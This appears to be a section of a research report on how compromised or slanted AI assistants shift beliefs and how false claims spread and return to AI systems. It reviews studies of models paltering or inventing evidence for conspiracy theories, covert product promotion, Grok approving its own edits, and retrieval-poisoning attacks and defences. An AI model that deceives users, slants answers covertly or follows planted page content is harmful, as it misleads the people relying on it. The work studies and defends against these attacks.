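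Costello's team tested selective truth more directly by instructing a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. Average belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the accuracy requirement. The effect was smaller partly because the model sometimes refused or ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 percent of its usual effect, although only 5.9 percent of its checked claims were clearly false. The team calls this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

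The same instruction hardly affected the model's ability to argue against conspiracy theories, so honesty does give the truth an advantage. Whether an assistant has that honesty built in depends on its developer. When the models were told to promote conspiracy theories and allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly complied, and belief rose by 23, 21 and 16 points. Built-in honesty protects well against an outsider or employee who can change only the instructions, but poorly against an owner who can retrain the model.

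### Influence that people don't notice

People in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Users of a compromised assistant wouldn't know, which could make them less wary.

In the experiment with slanted models, 81 percent of people's first messages about the obscure topics were just questions about what the topic was, much like search engine queries. Democrats who used the conservative model increased their support for a conservative position more than those who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal model moved the other way. In the budget task, Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved an average of 5.7 percent of the budget away from education, and Republicans who consulted the liberal one moved 6.6 percent away from public safety. The bias influenced people who noticed it about as much as those who didn't.

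Fisher and colleagues found that on topics liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction. Their study shows that a hidden slant can change beliefs, but 299 people and a handful of topics aren't enough to estimate how strong the effect usually is.

Hidden influence also affected real choices in a much larger experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2 percent did, and fewer than a quarter of them reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to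 hide the promotion, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book and 14.6 percent noticed a bias. Choosing a book matters much less to most people than voting, so participants may have been unusually easy to steer.

A slanted writing assistant can shift people's opinions even when they don't use its suggestions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that kept suggesting one side of the argument, and their opinions in a later survey moved towards that side. A study of 2,582 people, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same on other subjects, and most participants didn't notice the bias. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*,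 the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift, although *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success with warnings before a conversation.

Writing help can also affect readers who never use the assistant. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI made writers seem more opinionated than they were. The more the AI distorted their opinions, the more it persuaded readers.

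Omission may work in a similar way. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, and each choice felt like their own. But they could choose only from the ideas the assistant showed them, which left out half of the debate. The study had no comparison that could establish cause.

The closest older evidence on omission comes from search engines, where moving a page far down the results is almost the same as leaving it out, because few people read that far. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed undecided voters web pages about two candidates and changed only the order of the results. Preferences moved towards the candidate the top pages favoured, and many people didn't notice the bias.

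The e-book experiment suggests that order may not always matter this much. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8 percent of people chose one. That was more than the 20 percent expected by chance, but not significantly more than with the search engine. People know what they like to read, whereas Epstein's voters knew little about the candidates. Changing what an assistant shows first may therefore matter most on subjects its users know little about.

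### How long induced beliefs last

Most of the effect of a single conversation eventually disappears. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of ten months later, only about a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. But the participants had only one conversation, or at most several in a short period, while a compromised assistant could repeat its message whenever someone asked about the topic.

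Corrections worked well for conspiracy theories. After the model had argued for a theory, Costello's team told people that the model had misled them, then used another model to rebut its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a real attack, nobody could correct a falsehood this precisely until someone had discovered it, and many people who had read it would never see the correction. Any vote taken before the correction would also stand. Still, the result is good evidence that false beliefs from an AI are not unusually hard to remove.

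People were also reluctant to repeat what the model had persuaded them of. In another of the experiments, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the model had argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When it had argued for the theory, the proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, an assistant's falsehoods will spread less from person to person than the changes in private belief suggest.

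It is less clear whether an assistant loses people's trust by misleading them. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose slightly more among people who had heard the case for the theory than among those who had heard the case against it. An analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found the opposite.

### Why effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

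Ordinary assistants seem to leave their users better informed. In trials by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*), 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. The researchers, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that the move from search to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation. They tested assistants that nobody had deliberately corrupted, so the result doesn't measure the effect of an attack. It does mean that an attacker would first have to cancel out the gain in accuracy that an assistant normally produces.

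In two experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), chatbots were about as persuasive as human advocates and real campaign adverts. Chen's team estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and campaigns would struggle to get millions of voters to talk to a political chatbot. The team therefore judged that chatbots didn't yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies.

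That argument is much stronger against a campaign with its own chatbot than against someone who has compromised a popular assistant, because people already bring their questions to the popular assistant. But they must still ask about the subject the attacker wants to influence, and few would talk for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the 2026 contest, where participants were paid.

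Real voters also hear from newspapers, relatives and rival campaigns. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point, and caution that competing messages could also weaken an AI's influence outside an experiment. Such messages would help least in a data void such as the border region, where a student in Brazil is unlikely to hear a correction from a rival campaign.

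A slanted assistant also becomes less persuasive once the slant is public. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had been led to think it was politically biased. Its corrections were accurate, so publicity about one compromised assistant could make people less willing to accept true corrections from other assistants.

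### From one conversation to a whole electorate

The following calculation illustrates how the pieces fit together and isn't a forecast. Suppose 10 million people will vote in a referendum and someone has slanted some assistants' answers about it. The number of votes that change sides is

voters × share who ask an assistant × share of those who get a slanted answer × share of those who switch.

For the second factor, Luettgau's team found that as many as 13 percent of eligible British voters had used AI to find information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. The share is probably higher now. Assume that one in five of those people gets a slanted answer and that two in 100 of them switch sides as a result. Both numbers are guesses. The second can't be read directly from the experiments, because a person can move three points on a preference scale without changing their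 vote. The result is

10,000,000 × 0.13 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 5,200.

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, for a total change of 10,400 votes, or about 0.1 percentage points.

| Change to the starting assumptions | Votes switched | Change in the margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 0.10 |
| 30 percent of voters ask, instead of 13 | 12,000 | 0.24 |
| Everyone who asks gets a slanted answer | 26,000 | 0.52 |
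| 10 in 100 switch, instead of 2 | 26,000 | 0.52 |
| All three of these increases together | 300,000 | 6.0 |
| People ask a month before the vote, and a third of the effect remains | About 1,700 | 0.03 |
| Only one voter in 1,000 asks | 40 | Less than 0.001 |

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, and a very small value for one keeps the total small even if the others are large. An attacker with a very persuasive argument who reaches hardly anyone changes few beliefs. An owner who changes a dominant product might raise the share of slanted answers, and therefore the total, several times over, while a propagandist who plants pages on a well-documented subject might barely affect either.

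Whether a 0.1-point shift matters depends on how close the vote is. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, or about 0.01 points. Moldova's 2024 referendum on joining the European Union passed by about 0.7 points. A shift that size would have been more than enough to change the first result but not the second. Most elections are decided by much wider margins, and an attacker usually can't know in advance which ones will be close.

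In the border region example, average belief would change far too little for an opinion poll to detect. Each week, 120,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users got the false version. If their belief in it rose by an average of 12 points out of 100, the average across all users would rise by 0.0012 points. An attack on such an obscure subject could still succeed if the few people who asked about it included the journalist and the parliamentary aide, because other people rely on what they write.

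### What nobody has tested

A large attack would expose people for months to the same false answer from several assistants they trust. No published experiment has tested this, and the existing results could understate or overstate the effect. Someone who checks one assistant against another and finds that they agree may become much more certain than after any single conversation. But over several months that person would also have many chances to come across the truth, or might lose interest in the subject.

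The closest test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). People answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed some of them with an AI assistant, and then answered again. Each person had five conversations with the same assistant, which argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one only 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the reliable one 38 percent. People who ask about a distant war or an old political scandal rarely get such feedback, so experience alone is unlikely to teach them that an assistant is wrong.

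Other experiments suggest that the effects of repetition add up, at least for a while. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias, in simulations of a search engine, Twitter and a voice assistant, can cause increasingly large shifts in voting preferences. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgement. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. Familiarity may also increase trust. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it with each session. None of these experiments measured whether people adopted a false belief about the world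 and kept it for months.

Almost no research has tested whether an assistant can change beliefs by leaving out facts. Researchers could give two groups the same accurate answer, remove one important fact from one group's version, and compare what the groups conclude. No one has measured the effect on people who only glance at an AI summary above search results, although many people now encounter AI this way. Most of the experiments took place in Britain and the United States, so their results may not apply in countries with fewer independent newspapers.

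Researchers can't responsibly run the most direct test, which would leave thousands of people believing a harmful falsehood for half a year. They could test a harmless claim instead, for example by having several assistants emphasise the same true but little-known fact and measuring how many users believed it months later. They could also study records of real conversations before and after a known change to an assistant. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that such records are much more realistic than laboratory tasks but aren't designed to establish cause. An abrupt change to only one product, like the edits to Grok's prompt, would come closer to an experiment, because researchers could compare that product's users with users of other assistants over the same days.

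## How false answers spread and return to AI systems

The journalist in Kenya who printed the invented turnout figure gave the border region's occupiers an article by someone with no connection to them, which they couldn't easily have produced themselves. The article is part of a feedback loop in which an assistant repeats a false claim, a person or another AI system publishes it, and later assistants retrieve the new page or learn from it in training. The page looks like independent confirmation, although its author only copied the claim.

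Each round can also make the claim look more respectable. A newspaper repeats a claim from a blog post, or a journal article cites it, and each reader assumes that somebody earlier in the chain checked it. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, argue that deceivers exploit the commitments that normally make such chains trustworthy. A respectable format seems to help false claims get past AI systems too. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study of 20 language models by Omar and colleagues, who found that existing safeguards couldn't reliably catch false medical claims written in familiar clinical language.

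Whether the loop grows depends on how many new false pages each existing one leads to. If that number is *R* in every round, one planted page eventually leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

pages, provided that *R* is below 1. If *R* is 0.2, the total is 1.25 pages, so the loop adds very little. If *R* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *R* is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until somebody corrects the claim or people lose interest in it.

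### The disease that didn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets into language models. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The team left many clues that the condition was fake. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

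| Date | Event | Route |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First blog post appears | The team published it |
| April 13, 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the disease as real | Probably a web search that found the blog |
| April 26 and May 6, 2024 | The two preprints appear | The team posted them |
| November 27, 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* presents the disease as real | Its authors cited the second preprint, but how they found it is unknown |
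| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper | The journal *Nature* had made inquiries |
| May 2026 | Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT tell a reporter that the disease isn't real | News coverage, newer models or both |

The earliest chatbot answers about the fake illness came nearly two weeks before the first preprint, so the preprints can't explain them. Copilot gave one on April 13, according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), and NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Gemini gave one the same day. Training on the blog is also an unlikely explanation, because four weeks is very little time to train and release a new model. Several news reports have the order wrong. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, dates the chatbots' answers to the weeks after the two preprints.

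Copilot may have described bixonimania without finding any source. Models sometimes describe things that don't exist because a question mentions them. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models answered questions about invented microbes. They treated the microbes as real in 33.6 percent of answers, although the prompt allowed them to reply that a species was unknown. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for the best model to 92 percent for the worst. Copilot called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", which could have been a guess. Gemini gave blue light as the cause, as the team's invented description did, so it had more likely found the blog, unless the question itself mentioned blue light.

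Patients who only described their symptoms were unlikely to hear of bixonimania straight away. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the AI first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after ruling out other conditions and discussing screen use.

Three dermatologists in India wrote the *Cureus* paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). They examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). In one sentence of their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". None of their measurements depended on the disease, but it suited their argument because patients with darker circles reported more screen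 time.

The dermatologists may have found the preprint through AI or through an ordinary search. SEE Check, a fact-checking site, reports that researchers relied on AI-assisted searches, but it cites only Osmanovic Thunström's remark that they "probably asked AI".

The claim's return to AI systems is just as uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the *Cureus* paper made the models treat the disease as more real, but gave no comparison of answers from before and after its publication. The case is good evidence that a planted claim can reach both assistants and a peer-reviewed journal, but not that the claim then returned from the journal to assistants. The team's four blog posts and preprints led to one known journal paper in two years. On that crude count, *R* would be 0.25, though other papers may have repeated the claim unnoticed.

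Invented references are a much more common way for AI errors to enter journals. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of the biomedical archive PubMed Central that flagged thousands of references to articles that probably don't exist. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Authors, reviewers and editors had missed all the flagged references. The audit couldn't identify which models, if any, had produced them, but language models often invent references like these. A reference planted by an attacker would be harder to catch, because an editor who looked it up would find a real page.

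### An encyclopedia that other assistants cite

xAI launched Grokipedia, its AI-written rival to Wikipedia, on October 27, 2025. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that much of its content closely follows Wikipedia's, but that it cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable" or have blacklisted. A claim that those editors keep out of Wikipedia can therefore reappear in an article that looks much like a Wikipedia entry.

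Other companies' assistants soon began to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026 the Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The subjects included salaries in Iran's Basij militia and the life of the historian Richard Evans. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 Faces Questions Over Grokipedia Citations in Responses* reports that Claude also cited it, on subjects such as Scottish ales. Grokipedia's estimated 356,000 citations across AI systems are only about 1.4 percent of Wikipedia's 25 million, but it probably matters more in data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

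People became less involved in the articles over time. Readers could suggest corrections, but Grok accepted or rejected them and also suggested its own changes. By early 2026, Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in the Columbia Journalism Review. One company's model could write an article, then propose and approve a change to it, and another company's assistant could cite the result, all without a human editor.

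Grokipedia then stopped updating its articles. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions on those edits from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, and none of the text had changed. In August the article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June. They don't know whether xAI has abandoned the site or is preparing a major revision.

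The freeze leaves existing falsehoods in the articles, but it also stops new ones from entering through the suggestion form. Before April, Grok had approved 76.5 percent of factual suggestions, and the Tow Center found that half of all decisions took about three minutes or less. Some suggestions were attempts to slant articles politically. The speed and high approval rate probably made the process easy to exploit.

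Grokipedia's records would also make a planted claim hard to trace. After an apparent mass rewrite on March 14, the public log showed many previously accepted edits as rejected, even though several of the edits DiResta and Robertson checked were still in the articles. Wikipedia, by contrast, keeps every version of an article, so anyone can find out when a claim appeared and which account added it.

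### Agents that repeat one another

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often read text by other agents. Grokipedia is a real example of text passing from one company's AI to another's. Most of the evidence on how false claims spread through groups of agents comes from simulations.

In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju and colleagues (2024) simulated conversations among agents built on small open models. They altered one agent's weights so that it stated a false fact and argued for it persuasively. Other agents took up the claim. If their software saved the conversation and retrieved it later, they could repeat the falsehood after the altered agent had gone. The simulation reproduced the whole loop on a small scale, but it involved no live web, editors or users who might object.

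In another simulation, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had pairs of agents choose names and rewarded them for choosing the same one. Whole groups settled on a shared name, and a small minority that kept using a different one could sometimes get the rest to adopt it. The names were arbitrary, so the agents had no correct answer to defend. A false claim about a well-documented war would presumably meet more resistance.

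Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn about AI agents used to fake public agreement. They use "swarm" to mean a large group of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, remember past conversations and coordinate their posts. These accounts could make a fringe opinion look like common sense, and their posts could end up in the data that assistants learn from. This is a forecast, not a report of an operation that has done it.

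Part of the forecast is already possible. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its members until afterwards. The episode shows that AI-run accounts can pass as human. It doesn't show that a swarm can fake a consensus, because the accounts tried to change individual people's minds and didn't pretend to agree with one another. But assistants often read Reddit, and in the experiment with shared notes, several copies of a false claim did more damage than one. A swarm could therefore mislead an assistant even if it persuaded no human reader.

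### How quickly corrections work

Assistants that search the web can pick up a correction soon after it is published. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk, then repeating the questions after publication. It lists 33 cases in which at least one model made a major error before the fact check came out. Every model that had treated a fake photograph of a Ryanair window as real corrected its answer once the fact check was online. In other cases, the models cited Full Fact's article when they changed their answers.

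Full Fact lists five false claims that at least one model kept repeating. It also describes a sixth case, in which Grok corrected one error but introduced another, denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google put the same claims to the public Gemini website and got consistently correct answers, but it ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many fact checks were already online.

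Retractions take much longer and may not reach the affected assistants. The *Cureus* paper stood for 16 months before it was retracted. The notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, in *Retraction*) points to three irrelevant references in the paper, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the decision. Because the notice doesn't name bixonimania, an assistant that searched for the disease by name could find the original paper and miss the notice, unless the copy it found carried a retraction label. The newsletter aicentral points out that the correction came from outside, since neither the preprint server nor the journal's reviewers had caught the hoax.

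Editors can stop a false claim before it spreads, but only if they check sources. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers removed bixonimania from other papers. The published record would not show whether they did.

Model updates may also have helped. OpenAI and Google both attributed the bixonimania answers to earlier models, and newer models seem better at recognising invented names. In the test with microbes, GPT-5 rejected 97.5 percent of the invented names. But that test didn't include planted pages, which could make an invented name look familiar. The hoax was also famous by the time Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reported correct answers from Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. A web search would have found plenty of articles exposing it, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better models.

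| Claim | Appeared | Corrected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's replies about "white genocide" | May 14, 2025 | The same day | Hours |
| Some false claims in Full Fact's test | 2026 | After a fact check | Days from the fact check |
| Bixonimania in *Cureus* | November 27, 2024 | March 30, 2026 | 16 months |
| Bixonimania in Gemini's answers | April 13, 2024 | By May 2026 | At most 25 months |
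| Outdated articles in Grokipedia | From April 24, 2026 | Not by August 28, 2026 | More than 4 months |

The delays depended mostly on how soon someone able to correct the error noticed it. Millions of people could see Grok's replies, and xAI controlled the prompt. Few people were likely to check one sentence in a paper about dark circles. Because these are only the cases that somebody discovered, typical delays for planted falsehoods could be much longer.

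### When people stop believing true answers

Discovering a compromise can itself do harm. Suppose an attacker corrupts 10 of an assistant's next 1,000 answers and the other 990 are accurate. Users hear about the attack but don't know which subjects it affected, so they reject one answer in five at random. On average, they reject 198 accurate answers along with two false ones. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a vague warning can deprive users of more accurate answers than the attack did.

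The closest evidence that people react this way is the experiment in which ChatGPT's accurate corrections became less persuasive once participants thought it was biased. But they had heard a claim that it was biased, not that somebody had tampered with an assistant they relied on. The conspiracy experiments gave mixed results on trust.

Public behaviour so far doesn't suggest a collapse in trust. Weekly use of AI for news kept rising between 2025 and 2026, after the Grok incidents and heavy coverage of the Pravda network. That is weak evidence about trust, because people may use a convenient product they only half believe, and many probably never heard of either story.

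Real evidence may also become easier to dismiss, an effect that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested it on more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. When the politician falsely called the story misinformation, support for the politician rose among people who had read the report, but mostly not among those who had watched it. The study didn't cover AI assistants, but their answers are usually text, so the border region's occupiers might well succeed in dismissing an accurate account of the invasion as the product of a poisoned AI. They could do this without poisoning anything, as long as people knew that such attacks happen.

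Exaggerated reports could make this worse. According to aicentral, a viral thread about bixonimania claimed in May 2026 that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people. A reader who believed that number would have good reason to ignore all of ChatGPT's medical advice, including the correct advice that bixonimania doesn't exist.

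## Source diversity as a defence

A second source protects a reader only if whatever corrupted the first source probably didn't corrupt the second. A student who reads about the border region's vote on ten websites learns nothing more from the other nine if all ten copied one press release. Source diversity therefore depends less on the number of sources than on how differently they can fail. It matters at four levels: the documents behind one answer, the assistants one person consults, the developers in the market, and sources outside AI.

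### Reading each document separately

An ordinary assistant gives the model all the retrieved pages at once, so one planted page can change how the model treats the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each page separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the page doesn't help, and software then combines the answers.

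For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote. For other questions, it extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a page cannot raise the count by repeating its claim. The software then drops the rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the pages again.

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten pages to find out whether the border region voted, and two of them are planted. Of the eight genuine pages, six say there was no vote, one wrongly says there was, and one is irrelevant. The right answer leads by six votes to one. Each planted page can add only one vote to the false answer, so the final count is six to three. In general, the right answer is certain to win if its lead among the genuine pages is larger than the number of planted pages. If no genuine page repeats the falsehood, the requirement is:

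| Planted pages out of ten | Genuine pages left | Genuine pages that must give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 (impossible) |

This guarantee holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It always fails once half the pages are planted, but it can fail much earlier because many genuine pages may contain nothing useful. In a data void with only two useful genuine pages, two planted pages are enough to break it. The guarantee also doesn't help if most of the genuine pages are wrong.

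Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword method with a small model on 100 questions about current events, using ten Google results for each. With no attack, the method answered 71 percent correctly, compared with 69 percent for an undefended system. An alternative method, which combines the model's word probabilities instead of keywords, answered 62 percent correctly. With one planted page, the keyword method could guarantee a right answer to only 38 percent of the questions. But against an actual poisoning attack, it answered 72 percent correctly, while the undefended system fell to 16 percent. The main drawback was in longer answers, because keywords lose detail. The quality score for short biographies fell from 78 to 65 out of 100. Depending on the task and method, answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

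Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, reduced the loss of detail. Their software also gets a separate answer from each page, but then checks which answers contradict one another and keeps the largest group of pages without a contradiction. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The model then reads the full text of the surviving pages. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on a standard set of search questions, with and without a page containing hidden instructions to the model:

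| Method | Accuracy with no attack (percent) | Malicious page ranked first | Malicious page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

The two teams disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Xiang and colleagues ignore rankings because attackers can manipulate them, so a new blog's vote counts as much as a national health authority's. This can favour a fringe claim that happens to appear on several obscure sites. Shen and colleagues reply that search companies have spent more than two decades making high rankings hard to fake. Their argument is stronger for well-documented subjects than for data voids.

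Both methods assume that the attacker controls only a minority of the pages the model reads. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that makes the same assumption. It looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of all possible combinations of pages. With a fifth of the pages planted, it answered 71 percent of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1 percent. But its guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are free of planted pages. For example, ten pages form 45 pairs. Two planted pages leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but a third reduces the number to 21, and the guarantee no longer holds.

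An attacker can gain a majority of the retrieved pages by planting only a few. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, wrote three false passages per question for a system that reads five. All three reached the model in 52.9 percent of cases. When at least one did, the attack succeeded 51.2 percent of the time against both the RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG defences, only slightly less than the 57.6 percent with no defence. When there was no attack, the defences lowered accuracy from 32.8 to 21.6 percent. The test favoured the attacker because the researchers placed their passages directly among the candidates and did not have to get them past a web search engine.

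Li, Guo and Xu also tried the opposite approach, removing the group of passages that most resembled one another and the question. Attack success fell to 16.7 percent, but accuracy without an attack fell to 19.2 percent, because honest reports of the same event also resemble one another. A defence therefore can't use agreement among pages alone to tell a well-established fact from a coordinated lie.

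### Counting origins instead of pages

To tell whether two pages are independent, an assistant has to know where each got its information. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) traces each claim to its original sources and treats two claims as independent only if they share no original source. A claim with no traceable source can't count as independent support.

Suppose ten websites report the invented turnout figure. Seven reprint the occupying government's press release, two carry versions that an AI has reworded, and one interviews an "election observer" supplied by the government. Someone who counts websites finds ten sources. Software that matches text merges the seven reprints and finds four. If it also compares names and numbers, it may match the reworded versions too and find two. All ten reports come from one source, the government, but the text of the interview doesn't reveal that.

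Copying is common in ordinary journalism. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 percent closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches examined were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles.

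Text-matching software recognised 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by three AI models. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. The detection rate fell to 74 percent when a model added invented details to make its rewrites look original. The method caught only 17 percent of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) likewise found that similar wording is a poor guide to shared origin, and counts origins from provenance records instead.

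Even a good detector gives little protection to an assistant that accepts any claim with two sources. If the software recognises 92 percent of copies and an attacker publishes ten, the probability that at least one passes as a new source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

An attacker can improve those odds just by publishing more copies.

Current assistants often fail to check how many independent origins their sources have. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, the assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed the company's own check for correctness, but 33.2 percent relied on several links that led back to too few independent origins. Those answers were right, but a planted story could gain false support in the same way.

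Metales and colleagues tested how much repetition sways models by showing them false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21 and 90 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which any attacker with a language model can produce. Repetition can even outweigh a source's authority. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models that preferred a government source to a social media account often switched to the account's claim when it appeared twice.

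Some models can recognise a shared origin without taking it into account. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. In three sets of papers, it correctly identified the separate trial every time they asked. But when it weighed the evidence in a different conversation, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation every time. In each of two further sets, telling it to group papers by trial cut this error from four in five attempts to none. The sample is very small, but it suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix when reliable trial identifiers exist, though web pages rarely have anything similar.

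A blunt instruction can also make a model worse at judging claims. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three reports were reprints of one story, it rejected every claim, true or false. It had accepted 64 percent of the false claims after a single report with no note, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than counting the three reports as one source.

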